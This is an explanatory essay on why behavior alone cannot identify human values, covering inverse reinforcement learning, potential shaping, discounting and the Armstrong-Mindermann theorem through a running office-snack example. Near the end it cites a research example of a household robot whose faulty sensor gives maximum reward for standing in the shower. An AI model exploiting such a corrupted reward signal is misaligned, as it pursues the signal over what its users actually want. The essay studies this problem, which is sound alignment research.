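# Why Behavior Alone Cannot Identify Human Values, and Whether More Capable AI Changes That

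## What would it mean to learn a person's values from behavior?

Value inference means trying to work out what a person wants from what they do. Economists have practiced it since the 1940s as revealed preference. Computer scientists call their version inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), a field that Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell opened in 2000. IRL searches for the numerical goal behind observed behavior, the reverse of ordinary reinforcement learning, which searches for behavior that achieves a given goal. Rawat and Rust (2026) surveyed both traditions in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* and found that they had independently reached very similar mathematics.

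People who build AI systems want such methods because they often cannot write down the goal. For example, many people can demonstrate how to scramble an egg well, but nobody has a formula for it. The largest published application that Rawat and Rust know of used 110 million Google Maps trips to estimate how travelers weigh traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery against each other, and it improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24%. Developers of language models use a similar method when they train from human feedback. They ask people which of two answers is better, fit a numerical score to those choices, and train the model to earn a high score. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) traces current methods of this kind directly to the choice model that the economist Daniel McFadden published in 1974.

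A route planner is useful if its routes are good, even if the goal fitted to drivers' behavior doesn't match what any driver cares about. It is harder to say whether any amount of behavior can determine what a person values, because every record of behavior has more than one explanation, and some of those explanations imply different things about what the person wants.

### Policies, rewards and planners

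In computer science, a *policy* is a complete description of what a person would do, or with what probability, in every situation. A *reward function* represents the person's values by assigning a number to how good each action is in each situation. People do not automatically do what is best by their own values, so a model of them also needs a link from reward function to policy. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, call this link a *planner*. It is a function p that takes a reward function R and returns a policy p(R), and it contains all of the person's skill, bias, forgetfulness and shortsightedness. A *planner-reward pair* (p, R) is compatible with a policy π when p(R) = π. The *compatible set* contains all such pairs, which fit the data equally well. The learner observes only the policy and has to infer both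 the planner and the reward function from it.

Suppose an office worker named Maya finds a slice of cake and a bowl of fruit in the kitchen every afternoon. The cake is closer to her desk, and she takes it on 70% of days. Which does she prefer?

Most methods assume *noisy rationality*, also called Boltzmann rationality: a person chooses each option with probability proportional to the exponential of β times its value, where β measures how consistently they choose the better option. If Maya is choosing between cake and fruit, and cake is better for her by Δ, then P(cake) = σ(βΔ), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)) is the logistic function. At β = 0 she chooses by coin toss, and as β grows she gets closer to always choosing the better one. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, note that training from human feedback usually treats β as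 a fixed constant, which amounts to assuming that people's errors are uniform noise with no systematic bias.

Real errors do lean. Maya may have a habit of taking whatever is closest, so the model needs one more term, a pull b toward the nearest plate:

P(cake) = σ(βΔ + b)

Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, applies the same equation to people comparing AI systems' outputs. In it, β represents how attentive the evaluator is, and the added term represents defaults such as favoring whichever answer comes first.

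A 70% rate requires βΔ + b to equal ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. Many combinations do. Here are four, with Δ rounded to two decimals:

| Who Maya might be | β | b | Δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| She prefers cake and chooses somewhat noisily | 1 | 0 | +0.85 |
| She prefers cake half as strongly and chooses more consistently | 2 | 0 | +0.42 |
| She prefers fruit but takes what is nearest | 1 | 1.5 | −0.65 |
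| She prefers fruit and tends to choose against her own preference | −1 | 0 | −0.85 |

Suppose Maya takes cake on k days out of n. This record has the same probability under every row, 0.7^k × 0.3^(n−k), so the likelihood ratio between any two rows is exactly 1, however large n is. An observer who starts out thinking the cake-lover is ten times as likely as the fruit-lover will still think so at the end, whatever Maya eats.

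These four explanations are only examples, since the model reproduces Maya's record for any Δ and any β if b = 0.85 − βΔ. Xing proves more generally that for any set of pairwise choices, any scoring of the items and any nonnegative levels of attention, some set of defaults reproduces the data. Xing's requirement that β be nonnegative rules out the possibility that Maya acts against her own values. The requirement may well be sensible, but nothing in the snack record supports it, and it doesn't rule out the possibility that she prefers fruit but takes whatever is nearest.

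The evidence suggests that β varies too much between people to be treated as a constant. Xing reanalyzed an experiment in which 25 participants made 31,854 judgments about which of two rotated bars was closer to a target angle. Because the experimenters had set the angles, Xing could measure how steeply each person's choices responded to the size of the difference. The slopes ranged from 0.45 to 2.70. Perceptual judgments are not preferences, and the slope mixes attention with eyesight and effort. Still, this measurement was possible only because someone other than the participant already knew the right answer, and nobody knows the right answer for Maya's snack.

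The noise in a person's choices can also be interpreted in two ways, because, as Rawat and Rust show, the logistic formula can be derived in two ways. In the economists' version, the person always takes the best option, but part of what makes it best, such as today's mood, is invisible to the observer. In the version common in machine learning, the formula comes from adding a reward for randomness. Both versions give the same choice probabilities, so on the 30% of days when Maya takes fruit, she may have slipped or may have wanted fruit that day.

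### Identifiability and estimation error

Statisticians would say that behavior does not identify a person's values. A quantity is *identifiable* if unlimited data of a given kind, under stated assumptions, would determine it uniquely. *Identification and Statistical Decision Theory* (Manski, 2024) traces the idea to the economist Tjalling Koopmans, who in 1949 asked what a researcher could learn from knowing the exact probability distribution that generates the observations, which no finite sample could reveal. Whatever would still be unknown is an identification problem. The rest of the researcher's uncertainty is estimation error, which comes from having too few observations.

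Estimation error shrinks with more data. After 100 days, a statistician knows Maya's total, βΔ + b, to within about ±0.43 at 95% confidence. After 10,000 days, or about 27 years, the margin is about ±0.04. If the statistician also knows that β is 1 and b is 0, estimating the total is the same as estimating Δ.

Xing considers a more modest goal, learning only which of two options is better when β is known and there is no pull. The number of choices required grows in proportion to 1/(β²δ²), where δ is the size of the gap in value. With a gap of 0.85 and a permitted error rate of 5%, the formula gives a minimum of five choices when β is 1 and about 450 when β is 0.1. Learning from an inattentive chooser therefore takes many more choices, but it is possible unless β is 0, when the choices carry no information about Δ and no test can do better than a coin toss.

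When β, b and Δ are all unknown, observing more days makes the estimate of the total more precise but doesn't show how the total divides into parts. Xing expresses this through Fisher information, which measures how much one observation narrows an estimate. The information matrix for the three unknowns has rank one, so the learner can learn about only one combination of them from choices.

Manski's two remedies for an identification problem are to make stronger assumptions or to collect a different kind of data, rather than more of the same kind. In Maya's case, the second is easy to try by swapping the plates so that the fruit is nearer. If she loves cake and has no pull toward the nearest plate, she will still take cake on 70% of days. If she loves fruit but tends to take what is nearest, the pull now favors fruit, and her rate of taking cake falls to σ(−0.65 − 1.5), about 10%. A few weeks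 of this would tell these two possibilities apart. It would not identify the Maya who works against herself, since she would also still take cake on 70% of days.

### The two-world bound

*Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models* (Alpay and Alpay, 2026) uses non-identifiability to derive a lower bound on decision error. It considers a language model that reads an archive of a person's diary and messages, then advises on a serious choice, such as whether to join a church. If two possible worlds produce the same distribution over the entire archive but have different right actions, any procedure that relies only on the archive has an error rate of at least one half in at least one of them.

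The proof uses the fact that the archive has the same distribution in both worlds. The procedure's output therefore does too, even if the procedure is randomized. Let a₀ be the right action in the first world and a₁ the right action in the second, and let Q(a) be the probability that the procedure picks action a. It cannot pick both, so Q(a₀) + Q(a₁) is at most 1, and at least one of them is at most ½.

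Suppose an assistant must place a standing order for either cake or fruit, knowing only that Maya takes the cake on 70% of days. She may prefer cake, or she may prefer fruit but take whatever is nearest. If the assistant always orders cake, it is always right in the first case and always wrong in the second. If it tosses a coin, it is wrong half the time in either case. Any strategy that does better than the coin in one case does worse in the other, so none can guarantee being wrong less than half the time. This limit doesn't depend on computing power, cleverness or sample size, so it applies to both a spreadsheet and a superhuman AI.

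The proof requires the *full* observation laws of the two worlds to be identical, so it isn't enough that the worlds have looked alike so far. If Maya would react differently to swapped plates in the two worlds, and the assistant can swap them, the proof no longer applies to that pair. Alpay and Alpay list what would stop it from applying: reliable direct statements of preference, interventions, or a justified restriction on which worlds are possible. They describe their result as deliberately narrow and related to a theorem by Armstrong and Mindermann, who proved that with no assumptions about the planner, every reward function is compatible with every policy.

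The bound also concerns the worst case. If nearly everyone with a record like Maya's is a cake-lover, an assistant that assumes so will usually be right, but it would have to learn this from something other than such records.

The bound also has no effect when the same action is best in every candidate world. The two cake-loving Mayas in the table differ in β and Δ, but the assistant should order cake for both. Armstrong and Mindermann consider such differences of scale unproblematic because they don't change the ranking of options. But scale can matter when the options differ in price. If one unit of value is worth a dollar to Maya and cake costs 60 cents more than fruit, the cake is worth buying at Δ = 0.85 but not at Δ = 0.42.

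### The easy goal inference problem

So far the learner has had little data, but a capable AI could watch Maya in more than one kitchen. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, posed a problem in which the learner has unlimited computation and the person's complete policy, a lookup table of what she would do after any sequence of observations. The learner must find "any reasonable representation of any reasonable approximation to what that human wants." He called this the *easy* goal inference problem because it removes every practical obstacle, and he considered it wide open.

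This is a very large assumption. If Maya received a single yes-or-no observation a day, the table for one year would need 2^365 rows, a number with 110 digits. The full table covers every arrangement of every kitchen and what she would say to any question, in any mood, after any argument. A learner with this table can predict her perfectly, so it doesn't need to observe her further. Armstrong and Mindermann start from the same assumption because it removes estimation error and leaves only the question of interpretation.

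The table does not settle what Maya values. Suppose it shows that she takes the cake 70% of the time when the cake is nearer and 10% of the time when the fruit is. The learner can now separate the effect of distance (1.5) from the rest (−0.65), but it still has to decide whether that effect reflects a mistake or a value. Maya may have a lazy habit that keeps her from the fruit she would rather have, or sparing herself the walk may be worth 1.5 to her. Both accounts give the same probabilities in both kitchens, but they have different implications for a caterer who has to take one plate away and leave the other where it stands, with the cake nearer. The caterer should leave the fruit if the effect is a mistake, and the cake if Maya values the convenience. Her answers to questions about this are also entries in the table, and treating them as accurate reports of what she values requires an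 assumption about how her speech relates to her values.

Christiano thought the difficulty lay in sorting behavior into what a person wants and what she gets wrong. An AI that only predicts her behavior can imitate her without doing this, but an AI meant to choose better than she does has to do it. He doubted that writing down a model of human error would be any easier than writing down a complete model of human behavior, and he was unsure whether progress in AI would help. He thought enough cognitive science might produce an answer, but that it would more likely show that the question was not well defined. That would be a different problem from the two-world bound, which assumes that one of the worlds is the real one and that the learner cannot tell which. If there is no fact about whether Maya's pull toward the nearest plate is a mistake, the learner has missed nothing, and someone has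 to decide whether to count it as one.

For a given kind of data and set of assumptions, the ceiling on capability is the set of compatible candidates that would remain if a learner had unlimited data of that kind and unlimited computing power. No learner restricted to the same kind of data and the same assumptions can justifiably narrow the set further, however capable it is. Manski makes the corresponding point about decisions: no one can do better with a sample from a distribution than the best anyone could do with full knowledge of it. A more capable learner may approach the ceiling sooner and from fewer observations, but it needs a new kind of data or a new assumption to rise above it.

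Once the data includes a person's complete policy, there is no further behavioral data to collect. Armstrong and Mindermann are describing this setting when they write that existing IRL methods cannot establish a reasonable reward function "no matter how powerful they become." Their claim applies to methods without *normative assumptions*, which are premises about what counts as a mistake or as a value. Behavior cannot supply these premises, but the claim leaves open whether a capable AI could get them elsewhere, for instance from inside the brain or from what other people have written about mistakes.

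How much this kind of limit matters depends on the task. Christiano grants that simple error models are good enough in narrow domains, such as driving from one point to another. Nearly every plausible account of what a driver wants leads to much the same route, which fits the success of the Google Maps work. He expects the approach to fail for designing a city, running a company or setting policy, where two accounts of what a person wants can both fit everything the person has ever done and still imply very different next steps.

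## How much does behavior reveal if the person is assumed to be rational?

Suppose Maya never makes a mistake. She has no bias toward the nearest plate and always does what is best by her own values. An observer who knows this already has the planner and only needs to find the reward function, but many reward functions still fit. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) gives a constant reward, such as zero everywhere, as an extreme case. If nothing matters to Maya, every action is optimal, so any behavior fits. A reward of one point for each thing she does and none for anything else also fits, and would describe a person whose only wish is to act exactly as she does.

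In their 2000 paper, Ng and Russell addressed this problem by choosing the reward function under which the observed behavior beats the alternatives by the widest margin. This rules out a reward of zero everywhere, but only by adding an assumption. According to Rawat and Rust, later work showed that the widest-margin reward is also the best guess of a learner who expected most rewards to be zero before seeing any behavior.

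Observers can learn more from someone who chooses imperfectly. If Maya is perfectly rational and takes cake every day, they learn only that cake is at least as good as the alternative. If she is noisily rational and takes it on 73% of days, and they know β, they also learn how much better it is. A reward of zero everywhere no longer fits, because she would then take cake on only about half of days. Most of the exact results therefore assume noisy rationality with a known β, although in practice observers don't know β.

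### Potential shaping

So far, Maya's snack has had no effect on the following day. Suppose now that when she takes cake, colleagues join her in the kitchen the next day, and when she takes fruit, she eats alone the next day. The kitchen then has two *states*, alone and in company. Suppose also that a reward tomorrow counts half as much to her as the same reward today, so that her *discount factor*, γ, is 0.5. Here are two reward functions she might have:

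| | Cake-lover | Company-seeker |
|---|---|---|
| Cake, alone | 1 | −1 |
| Fruit, alone | 0 | 0 |
| Cake, in company | 1 | 3 |
| Fruit, in company | 0 | 4 |

The cake-lover prefers cake to fruit by 1 and is indifferent to company. The company-seeker prefers fruit by 1 and values company at 4. By choosing cake, she gives up 1 today but gets company tomorrow, which is worth 0.5 × 4 = 2 today, so cake is better by 1 overall, as it is for the cake-lover. With β = 1, both take cake on σ(1), or 73%, of days, whether or not they have company, so no record from this office, however long, could show which snack Maya likes.

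*Potential shaping* is the general method for producing such pairs. It assigns any number Φ(s) to each state and adds Φ(s) − γΦ(s′) to the reward for moving from state s to state s′. Setting Φ to 0 for alone and 4 for company turns the cake-lover's rewards into the company-seeker's. For example, the reward for cake when alone goes from 1 to 1 + 0 − 0.5 × 4 = −1. Over time the additions cancel, because the amount subtracted for the next state is added back, after discounting, the following day. Only Φ for the starting state remains, and she cannot change that state.

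Ng, Harada and Russell introduced potential shaping in 1999 as a way to add hints to a reward function so that an artificial agent learns faster, without changing which behavior is best. Adamczyk, Arriojas and colleagues (2022), in *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning*, extended the technique to noisily rational agents. They also noted, using the theorem of Cao and colleagues, that no other kind of change to the reward preserves such an agent's policy.

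### Every reward function behind a noisily rational policy

That theorem describes the whole compatible set for a noisily rational person in one environment. Let f(s,a) be the reward for action a in state s, let T(s′|s,a) be the probability that the action leads to state s′, and let λ = 1/β measure the noise. Let V(s) be the value of being in state s, counting everything that follows, and let Q(s,a) be the value of taking action a there:

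Q(s,a) = f(s,a) + γ Σ T(s′|s,a) V(s′)

The sum runs over possible next states. A noisily rational person chooses action a with probability

π(a|s) = exp[(Q(s,a) − V(s))/λ]

Taking logarithms gives λ log π(a|s) = Q(s,a) − V(s). Substituting for Q and solving for the reward gives

f(s,a) = λ log π(a|s) + V(s) − γ Σ T(s′|s,a) V(s′)

An observer who watches for long enough can estimate π and T, but not V. Cao and colleagues proved that V could be any function. Any function v can replace V in the last equation to define a reward f. The value of each action, Q(s,a) = f(s,a) + γ Σ T(s′|s,a) v(s′), is then λ log π(a|s) + v(s). For a noisily rational person, the value of a state must equal λ log Σ exp(Q(s,a)/λ), where the sum runs over actions. Substituting for Q gives v(s) + λ log Σ π(a|s), which equals v(s) because the probabilities sum to 1. The requirement has only one solution because γ is less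 than 1, so v is the value function for f, and a person with reward f follows exactly the policy π.

In Maya's office, the cake-lover corresponds to a v of 2.63 in both states, and the company-seeker to a v of 2.63 when alone and 6.63 in company.

Counting the unknowns gives the same answer. With n states and k actions, there are nk rewards to find. The probabilities in each state sum to 1, so the policy supplies only n(k − 1) independent numbers, which leaves n free. Maya has four rewards and two independent probabilities, so two numbers are free. One adds the same constant to every reward and never affects a choice. The other determines how much she cares about company, and therefore whether she likes cake.

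The simplest choice is v = 0, which makes the reward λ log π(a|s), so it reflects only how likely the person is to take each action in each state. Cao and colleagues point out that many IRL methods implicitly treat v as constant, which amounts to assuming that the person ignores the future. In Maya's case, those methods would return the cake-lover's reward.

### The same gap in econometrics

Economists found this gap earlier in models of *dynamic discrete choice*, which they use to infer preferences from decisions over time, such as when a bus operator replaces an engine. Rawat and Rust credit the finding to several papers, including Rust (1994) and Magnac and Thesmar (2002). Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, restates Magnac and Thesmar's result in machine learning notation: two reward functions produce the same noisily rational policy if and only if they differ by potential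 shaping.

The gap matters to economists because they want to predict how people will respond to changes that nobody has tried. For instance, Denmark has long had one of the world's highest taxes on new cars, so there is little data on how people there would respond to a lower one. Economists estimated car owners' preferences under the high tax and used them to simulate alternatives. A reward function can fit current behavior perfectly without matching people's actual preferences, and a simulation based on it can then make wrong predictions.

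Their usual remedy is to fix the reward of one action in every state, called the *anchor*. Kang's proof that this is sufficient sets λ = 1 and the anchor's reward to zero. First, the observer uses the choice frequencies to calculate the difference in Q between each action and the anchor. Next, because the anchor's reward is zero, the equation for its value reduces to V(s) = −log π(anchor|s) + γ Σ T(s′|s,anchor) V(s′). V is the only unknown, and the equation has one solution. Once V is known, the observer can calculate every remaining reward.

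If an economist sets the reward for fruit to zero in both of Maya's states, the method returns the cake-lover. If Maya is really the company-seeker, that anchor is wrong, since fruit in company is worth 4 to her. The model would still reproduce her behavior perfectly, even though it gets her taste in snacks backwards. Kang calls the anchor a normalization that does not restrict which preferences the model can represent, which is true in the sense that the anchored model can fit any noisily rational policy in the office where the economist observed her. Rawat and Rust call the assumption "far from innocuous" because its errors appear when the economist predicts behavior somewhere else. Their description is more relevant to learning what someone values.

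Some anchors are easier to defend than others. In the bus example, the anchor is replacing the engine, and the model takes the cost of a new engine as given. Rawat and Rust also describe a study of serialized fiction by Lee and colleagues, who set the reward for abandoning a series to zero. It seems reasonable that someone who stops reading gets nothing more from the story. It is much less obvious that eating fruit among colleagues is worth exactly as much as eating it alone.

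All of this assumes the observer knows γ and T. An observer who doesn't know γ can't separate how patient Maya is from how much she values company. If she prefers fruit by 1, she takes cake on 73% of days whenever γ times the value of company is 2. She could value company at 4 with a γ of 0.5, at 20 with a γ of 0.1, or at about 2.2 with a γ of 0.9. Rawat and Rust report that economists often just assume a discount factor, although restricting the reward function or observing people with different planning horizons can make it identifiable.

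Beliefs create a similar problem, because Maya acts on what she thinks cake will lead to. Suppose her colleagues come and go at random, but she is convinced that cake attracts them. She may choose cake because she wants company. An economist who assumes *rational expectations*, that people's beliefs match the true probabilities, will see that cake has no effect on company and conclude that she loves cake. In Maya's kitchen, the unknowns now include four rewards, one discount factor and four beliefs about the chance of company tomorrow, but her policy still gives us only two numbers.

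Economists can infer beliefs if they assume the rewards instead. In one study that Rawat and Rust describe, Anderson and colleagues assumed that professional tennis players value winning a game at 1 and losing it at 0. They could then estimate what servers believed about their chances with different serves, and they attributed the servers' suboptimal play to distorted beliefs. The assumption about rewards is plausible because the rules of tennis define winning, but most situations in life have no such rules.

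### Watching the person in more than one environment

The observer can also change what Maya's choices lead to. If her colleagues move to another building, cake no longer brings company. The cake-lover carries on as before, but the company-seeker now has no reason to eat the snack she likes less. Changes in patience or in the time remaining also separate them:

| Situation | Cake-lover takes cake | Company-seeker takes cake |
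|---|---|---|
| Original office | 73% | 73% |
| Colleagues have moved away | 73% | 27% |
| Same rewards, but γ = 0.25 | 73% | 50% |
| Last day before the office closes for good | 73% | 27% |

Cao and colleagues proved a general version of this. Suppose two noisily rational people share a reward function but have different discount factors or face different dynamics. If these differ enough, in a sense the theorem makes precise, at most one reward function fits both policies, up to an added constant. If none fits, at least one assumption is false. They also proved that, under certain conditions on the environment, a known final date can be enough to identify the reward function up to a constant, because the future matters less as the end approaches.

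The environments have to differ substantially for this to work well with limited data. Suppose that, after some colleagues leave, cake brings company with a probability of 0.9 instead of 1. The company-seeker would then take cake on 69% of days, only four percentage points below the cake-lover. That gap would take about 500 days to reach twice the standard error. When all the colleagues move away, the gap is 46 points and a few days are enough.

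Christiano's lookup table gives Maya's complete policy, covering every office, set of colleagues and closing date. If she were noisily rational, with a known β, accurate beliefs and a known way of discounting, the table would determine her reward function up to a constant. Under those assumptions, a more capable observer who could arrange the right experiments would resolve the ambiguity that Cao and colleagues describe. Christiano's problem remains ambiguous because the observer does not know the planner.

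Another way to narrow the set is to assume that rewards depend only on the state a person is in and not on what they do there. In Maya's original office, this assumption implies that she doesn't care what she eats and values company at 2. The assumption works better in robotics. Rawat and Rust describe an experiment by Fu and colleagues in which a simulated four-legged "ant" loses the use of two legs. An agent that had learned to imitate the original gait failed completely, but one that had learned a separate reward for the task could use that reward to develop a new, crawling gait. Kang lists four conditions for this method's theoretical guarantee, including state-only rewards and deterministic dynamics, and shows that the ambiguity returns if any one fails.

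### Which ambiguities are harmless?

An assistant that stocks the kitchen in Maya's original office can order cake whether she is a cake-lover or a company-seeker, but if it advises her on moving to another office, it needs to know which she is. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, turned this observation into a general test. Ambiguity is harmless for a given use if all the reward functions that would produce the same data also give the same answer for that use. They then worked out what several kinds of data leave open, assuming an unlimited supply:

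| Data | What remains open | Enough to find the best policy in the same environment? |
|---|---|---|
| All the optimal actions in each state | Any change that keeps the same actions optimal | Yes |
| Choices of a noisily rational person | Potential shaping, and how reward is divided among an action's possible outcomes | Yes |
| Noisy comparisons of short sequences of events | Rewards for events that cannot happen | Yes |
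| Error-free comparisons of the same sequences | At least the scale of the rewards, and in some environments much more | Not always |

Error-free comparisons reveal less than noisy ones because they show only which sequence is better. If a noisily rational person prefers one sequence to its alternative 73% of the time and another 95% of the time, the rates indicate how much better each one is. An agent needs this information to choose between gambles. Noisy comparisons have this advantage only if the noise has exactly the assumed form.

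Potential shaping doesn't cover the ambiguity in the table's second row. Suppose that cake brings company half the time, and that the reward for eating it depends on whether company follows. Maya might get 2 if it does and 0 if it doesn't, or the reverse. Both average out to 1, so she behaves the same way. In an office where cake always brings company, eating it would be worth 2 under the first reward function and 0 under the second. Skalse and colleagues proved that, wherever the new dynamics differ from the old, one can choose any average rewards for the actions and find a reward function compatible with the old behavior that produces them. This result requires rewards that depend on how an action turns out. If they depend only on the state and the action, as in the theorem of Cao and colleagues, potential shaping is the only ambiguity left, though it is enough to mislead an assistant about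 the company-seeker.

Combining two kinds of data helps when each resolves an ambiguity that the other leaves. But Skalse and colleagues found that most kinds of data leave similar ambiguities when they all come from one environment, and they too recommend collecting data from several environments.

### When people discount inconsistently

Harmlessness in the original environment also depends on how the person discounts future rewards. The results so far assume exponential discounting, in which each further day of delay reduces a reward by the same factor. Behavioral research suggests that people are closer to *hyperbolic* discounting, in which a reward after t steps gets a weight of 1/(1 + kt). Skalse and Abate (2025), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, give the example of a gym membership. Buying it has a reward of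 −1, exercising −16, and enjoying the benefits 30. With k = 1, the plan is initially worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1, compared with 0 for going home. Once the person has bought the membership, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so they prefer to go home.

Rationality then has more than one meaning. A *resolute* person sticks to the original plan and exercises. A *naive* person fails to foresee the change of mind, so they buy the membership and then go home. A *sophisticated* person foresees it and never buys the membership. An observer who wants to infer values from behavior must decide which model applies.

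Skalse and Abate proved that for noisy versions of the naive and sophisticated models, behavior determines the reward function up to a modified form of potential shaping. Unlike the ambiguity in the exponential case, this ambiguity generally affects which policy is best in the same environment, if "best" means best under consistent, exponential discounting. In nearly every environment where episodes have a bounded length, some reward function compatible with the behavior has a different best policy, unless the person discounts the next step at the same rate as the exponential standard.

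The underlying problem is that the discounting that produced the behavior differs from the discounting used to give advice, and it can arise even when both are exponential. Suppose Maya likes cake more than fruit by 3 but values company at −4. With a γ of 0.5, cake comes out ahead by 3 − 2 = 1, so she behaves exactly like the cake-lover. An assistant that plans for her more patiently, with a γ of 0.9, should choose fruit for this Maya, since 3 − 3.6 is negative, but cake for the cake-lover. Many people would want an assistant to be more patient than they are, but their ordinary behavior doesn't contain enough information for it to plan that way reliably.

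### How quickly can a learner reach the compatible set?

*Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) proves stronger guarantees on how quickly IRL learns when the reward is a weighted sum of known features. In earlier guarantees, the excess error shrank in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of demonstrations. The paper proves a rate of 1/n for both the gap between the learned behavior and the best available fit and the squared error in the weights. With 100 times as many demonstrations, these guaranteed errors fall by a factor of 100 instead of 10. The paper also proves that, in deterministic environments with a correct model, no method can improve on the rate for the weights by more than logarithmic factors, a limit that applies even to a very capable learner if it has only the demonstrations.

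Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour count an error in the weights more heavily the more it affects the fit to behavior, so they don't count an error that leaves the fit unchanged. In Maya's office, for example, one feature could be eating cake and the other having company. Her behavior depends only on the weight for cake plus half the weight for company. The cake-lover has weights of 1 and 0, and the company-seeker has weights of −1 and 4, so both have a total of 1. With faster learning, the estimate reaches that total sooner, but it can still be any pair of weights that gives the total, and more days in the same office don't narrow the range of possible pairs.

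### Why rationality is good enough for Google Maps

The Google Maps study by Barnes and colleagues shows that this can matter little in practice. Their reward function had 360 million parameters, and very likely not all of them correspond to things travelers value, but the recommended routes still improved.

Rawat and Rust explain why a similar project on Shanghai's road network succeeded, though not why the rationality assumption works for Google Maps. Roads have predictable dynamics, since a left turn reliably leads to the street on the left, and the project aimed to match observed trips, not to predict behavior in a changed world. Much the same seems true of Google Maps, which recommends routes on largely the same roads where it observed people traveling. Potential shaping is harmless for that use, by the test that Skalse and colleagues propose. Drivers also repeat many of their trips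 and can notice when a route is slow, so their choices are probably closer to rational than most human choices. In an earlier study of Pittsburgh taxi drivers, a noisy-rationality model correctly predicted nearly 80% of the paths held back for testing.

The assumption becomes less safe when the roads change. Rawat and Rust warn that if developers infer a self-driving car's reward function from city traffic, and their method confuses drivers' preferences with the city's dynamics, the car may perform badly in the countryside. The assumption can also fail on familiar roads if drivers share a false belief. If they avoid a road only because they wrongly think it is slow, the fitted reward function will include a dislike of that road, and the app will keep recommending the longer way home.

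## What can be learned when the person's rationality is also unknown?

Drivers who share a false belief about one road depart from rationality in one simple way. Most people also put things off, forget, follow habits and plan only a few steps ahead. It is usually unclear which of these caused a given choice, so a learner has to infer the planner as well as the reward function.

Armstrong and Mindermann ask how much such a learner could infer if it already knew the environment and the person's whole policy. To keep the mathematics simple, they consider policies that pick one action in each state, and rewards between −1 and 1. They place no restrictions on the planner. Suppose Maya's policy is always to take cake when she is alone in the kitchen and fruit when she has company.

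### Every reward function fits

Armstrong and Mindermann's Theorem 1 has two parts:

- For every policy π and every reward function R, there is a planner p such that p(R) = π.
- For every planner p and every policy π that p can produce, there is a reward function R such that p(R) = π.

To prove the first part, let p be the planner with p(R) = π for every reward function R. The second part follows from the definition of a planner that can produce π. Maya's behavior therefore rules out no reward functions, only planners that could never produce it, such as one that makes her take cake every day.

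A learner that starts out thinking all planners are equally likely can't learn anything about Maya's values from her behavior. Suppose each of her four rewards (cake or fruit, alone or in company) can only be −1, 0 or 1. There are then 81 reward functions and four policies. A planner assigns one policy to each reward function, so there are 4^81 planners, a number with 49 digits. For any reward function, exactly a quarter of the planners assign it Maya's actual policy. Her behavior therefore has a probability of 1/4 under every reward function, and by Bayes' rule the learner's beliefs about her values don't change. With other starting beliefs about planners they might change, but the learner can't work out from Maya's behavior which starting beliefs to have.

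### Explanations built from the policy alone

Armstrong and Mindermann construct three planner-reward pairs that fit any policy. For Maya, they look like this:

| | Indifferent planner | Greedy planner | Anti-greedy planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cake, alone (what she does) | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| Fruit, alone | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Cake, in company | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Fruit, in company (what she does) | 0 | 1 | −1 |

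The indifferent planner from the proof produces her policy regardless of the rewards, so it can be paired with a reward of zero everywhere. The greedy planner takes the action with the highest immediate reward. It produces her policy when paired with the reward function R_π, which gives 1 for doing what the policy does and 0 for anything else. The anti-greedy planner takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, so it produces the same behavior from −R_π.

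None of these pairs helps an assistant much. If Maya wants nothing, any snack will do. If she wants only to do what she already does, the assistant should leave everything as it is. If her reward function is −R_π, the assistant should reverse every choice she makes, bringing her fruit when she is alone and cake when she has company.

### The twin with opposite values

The anti-greedy pair is a special case of a more general construction. For any planner p, define −p as the planner that treats each reward function the way p treats its negative, so that −p(R) = p(−R). If (p, R) is compatible with a policy π, then so is (−p, −R), because the two minus signs cancel:

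−p(−R) = p(−(−R)) = p(R) = π

Every explanation of a person's behavior therefore has a twin that predicts exactly the same behavior and attributes the opposite values to them.

Both the original explanation and its twin can describe familiar kinds of people. Suppose Maya prefers fruit everywhere, with a reward of 1 for fruit and 0 for cake. Her planner takes the better option in company and the worse one when she is alone, because she gives in to temptation when nobody is watching. In the twin, fruit has a reward of −1 and cake 0, so she prefers cake everywhere. The reversed planner takes the better option when she is alone and the worse one in company, because she is embarrassed to eat cake in front of colleagues.

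### How much could an AI get wrong?

An AI wouldn't need to know Maya's reward function if some policy were good enough under all the candidates. Armstrong and Mindermann rule this out with a theorem from *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017), which studies agents that receive faulty information about their rewards. In one example, a household robot's sensor reports the maximum reward whenever the robot stands in the shower. The robot could ignore the sensor and bake cakes, but it can't tell whether the reports about cakes are the faulty ones. In Maya's case, her behavior is the faulty signal, and her planner distorts it.

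A policy's *regret* is how much less value it achieves than the best available policy, as measured by the true reward function. The theorem is that, whatever policy the AI follows, some compatible reward function gives that policy at least half of the largest regret that any policy could have under any reward function.

To see why, let R be a reward function, V the total reward that the AI's policy earns under R, and M and m the most and the least that any policy could earn under R. The AI's regret under R is M − V. Under −R every total changes sign, so the best policy earns −m, the AI earns −V, and its regret is V − m. The two regrets add up to M − m, so at least one of them must be at least half of M − m. If R is the reward function for which M − m is largest, then M − m is the worst regret possible, and by Theorem 1 both R and −R are compatible with the person's behavior.

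Suppose an assistant orders Maya's snack for ten days. The snack she prefers is worth 1 to her, and the other is worth −1. Ordering the wrong snack every day gives the worst possible regret, which is 20.

| Assistant's plan | Regret if she prefers cake | Regret if she prefers fruit |
|---|---|---|
| Cake every day | 0 | 20 |
| Cake on seven days, fruit on three | 6 | 14 |
| Cake and fruit on alternate days | 10 | 10 |

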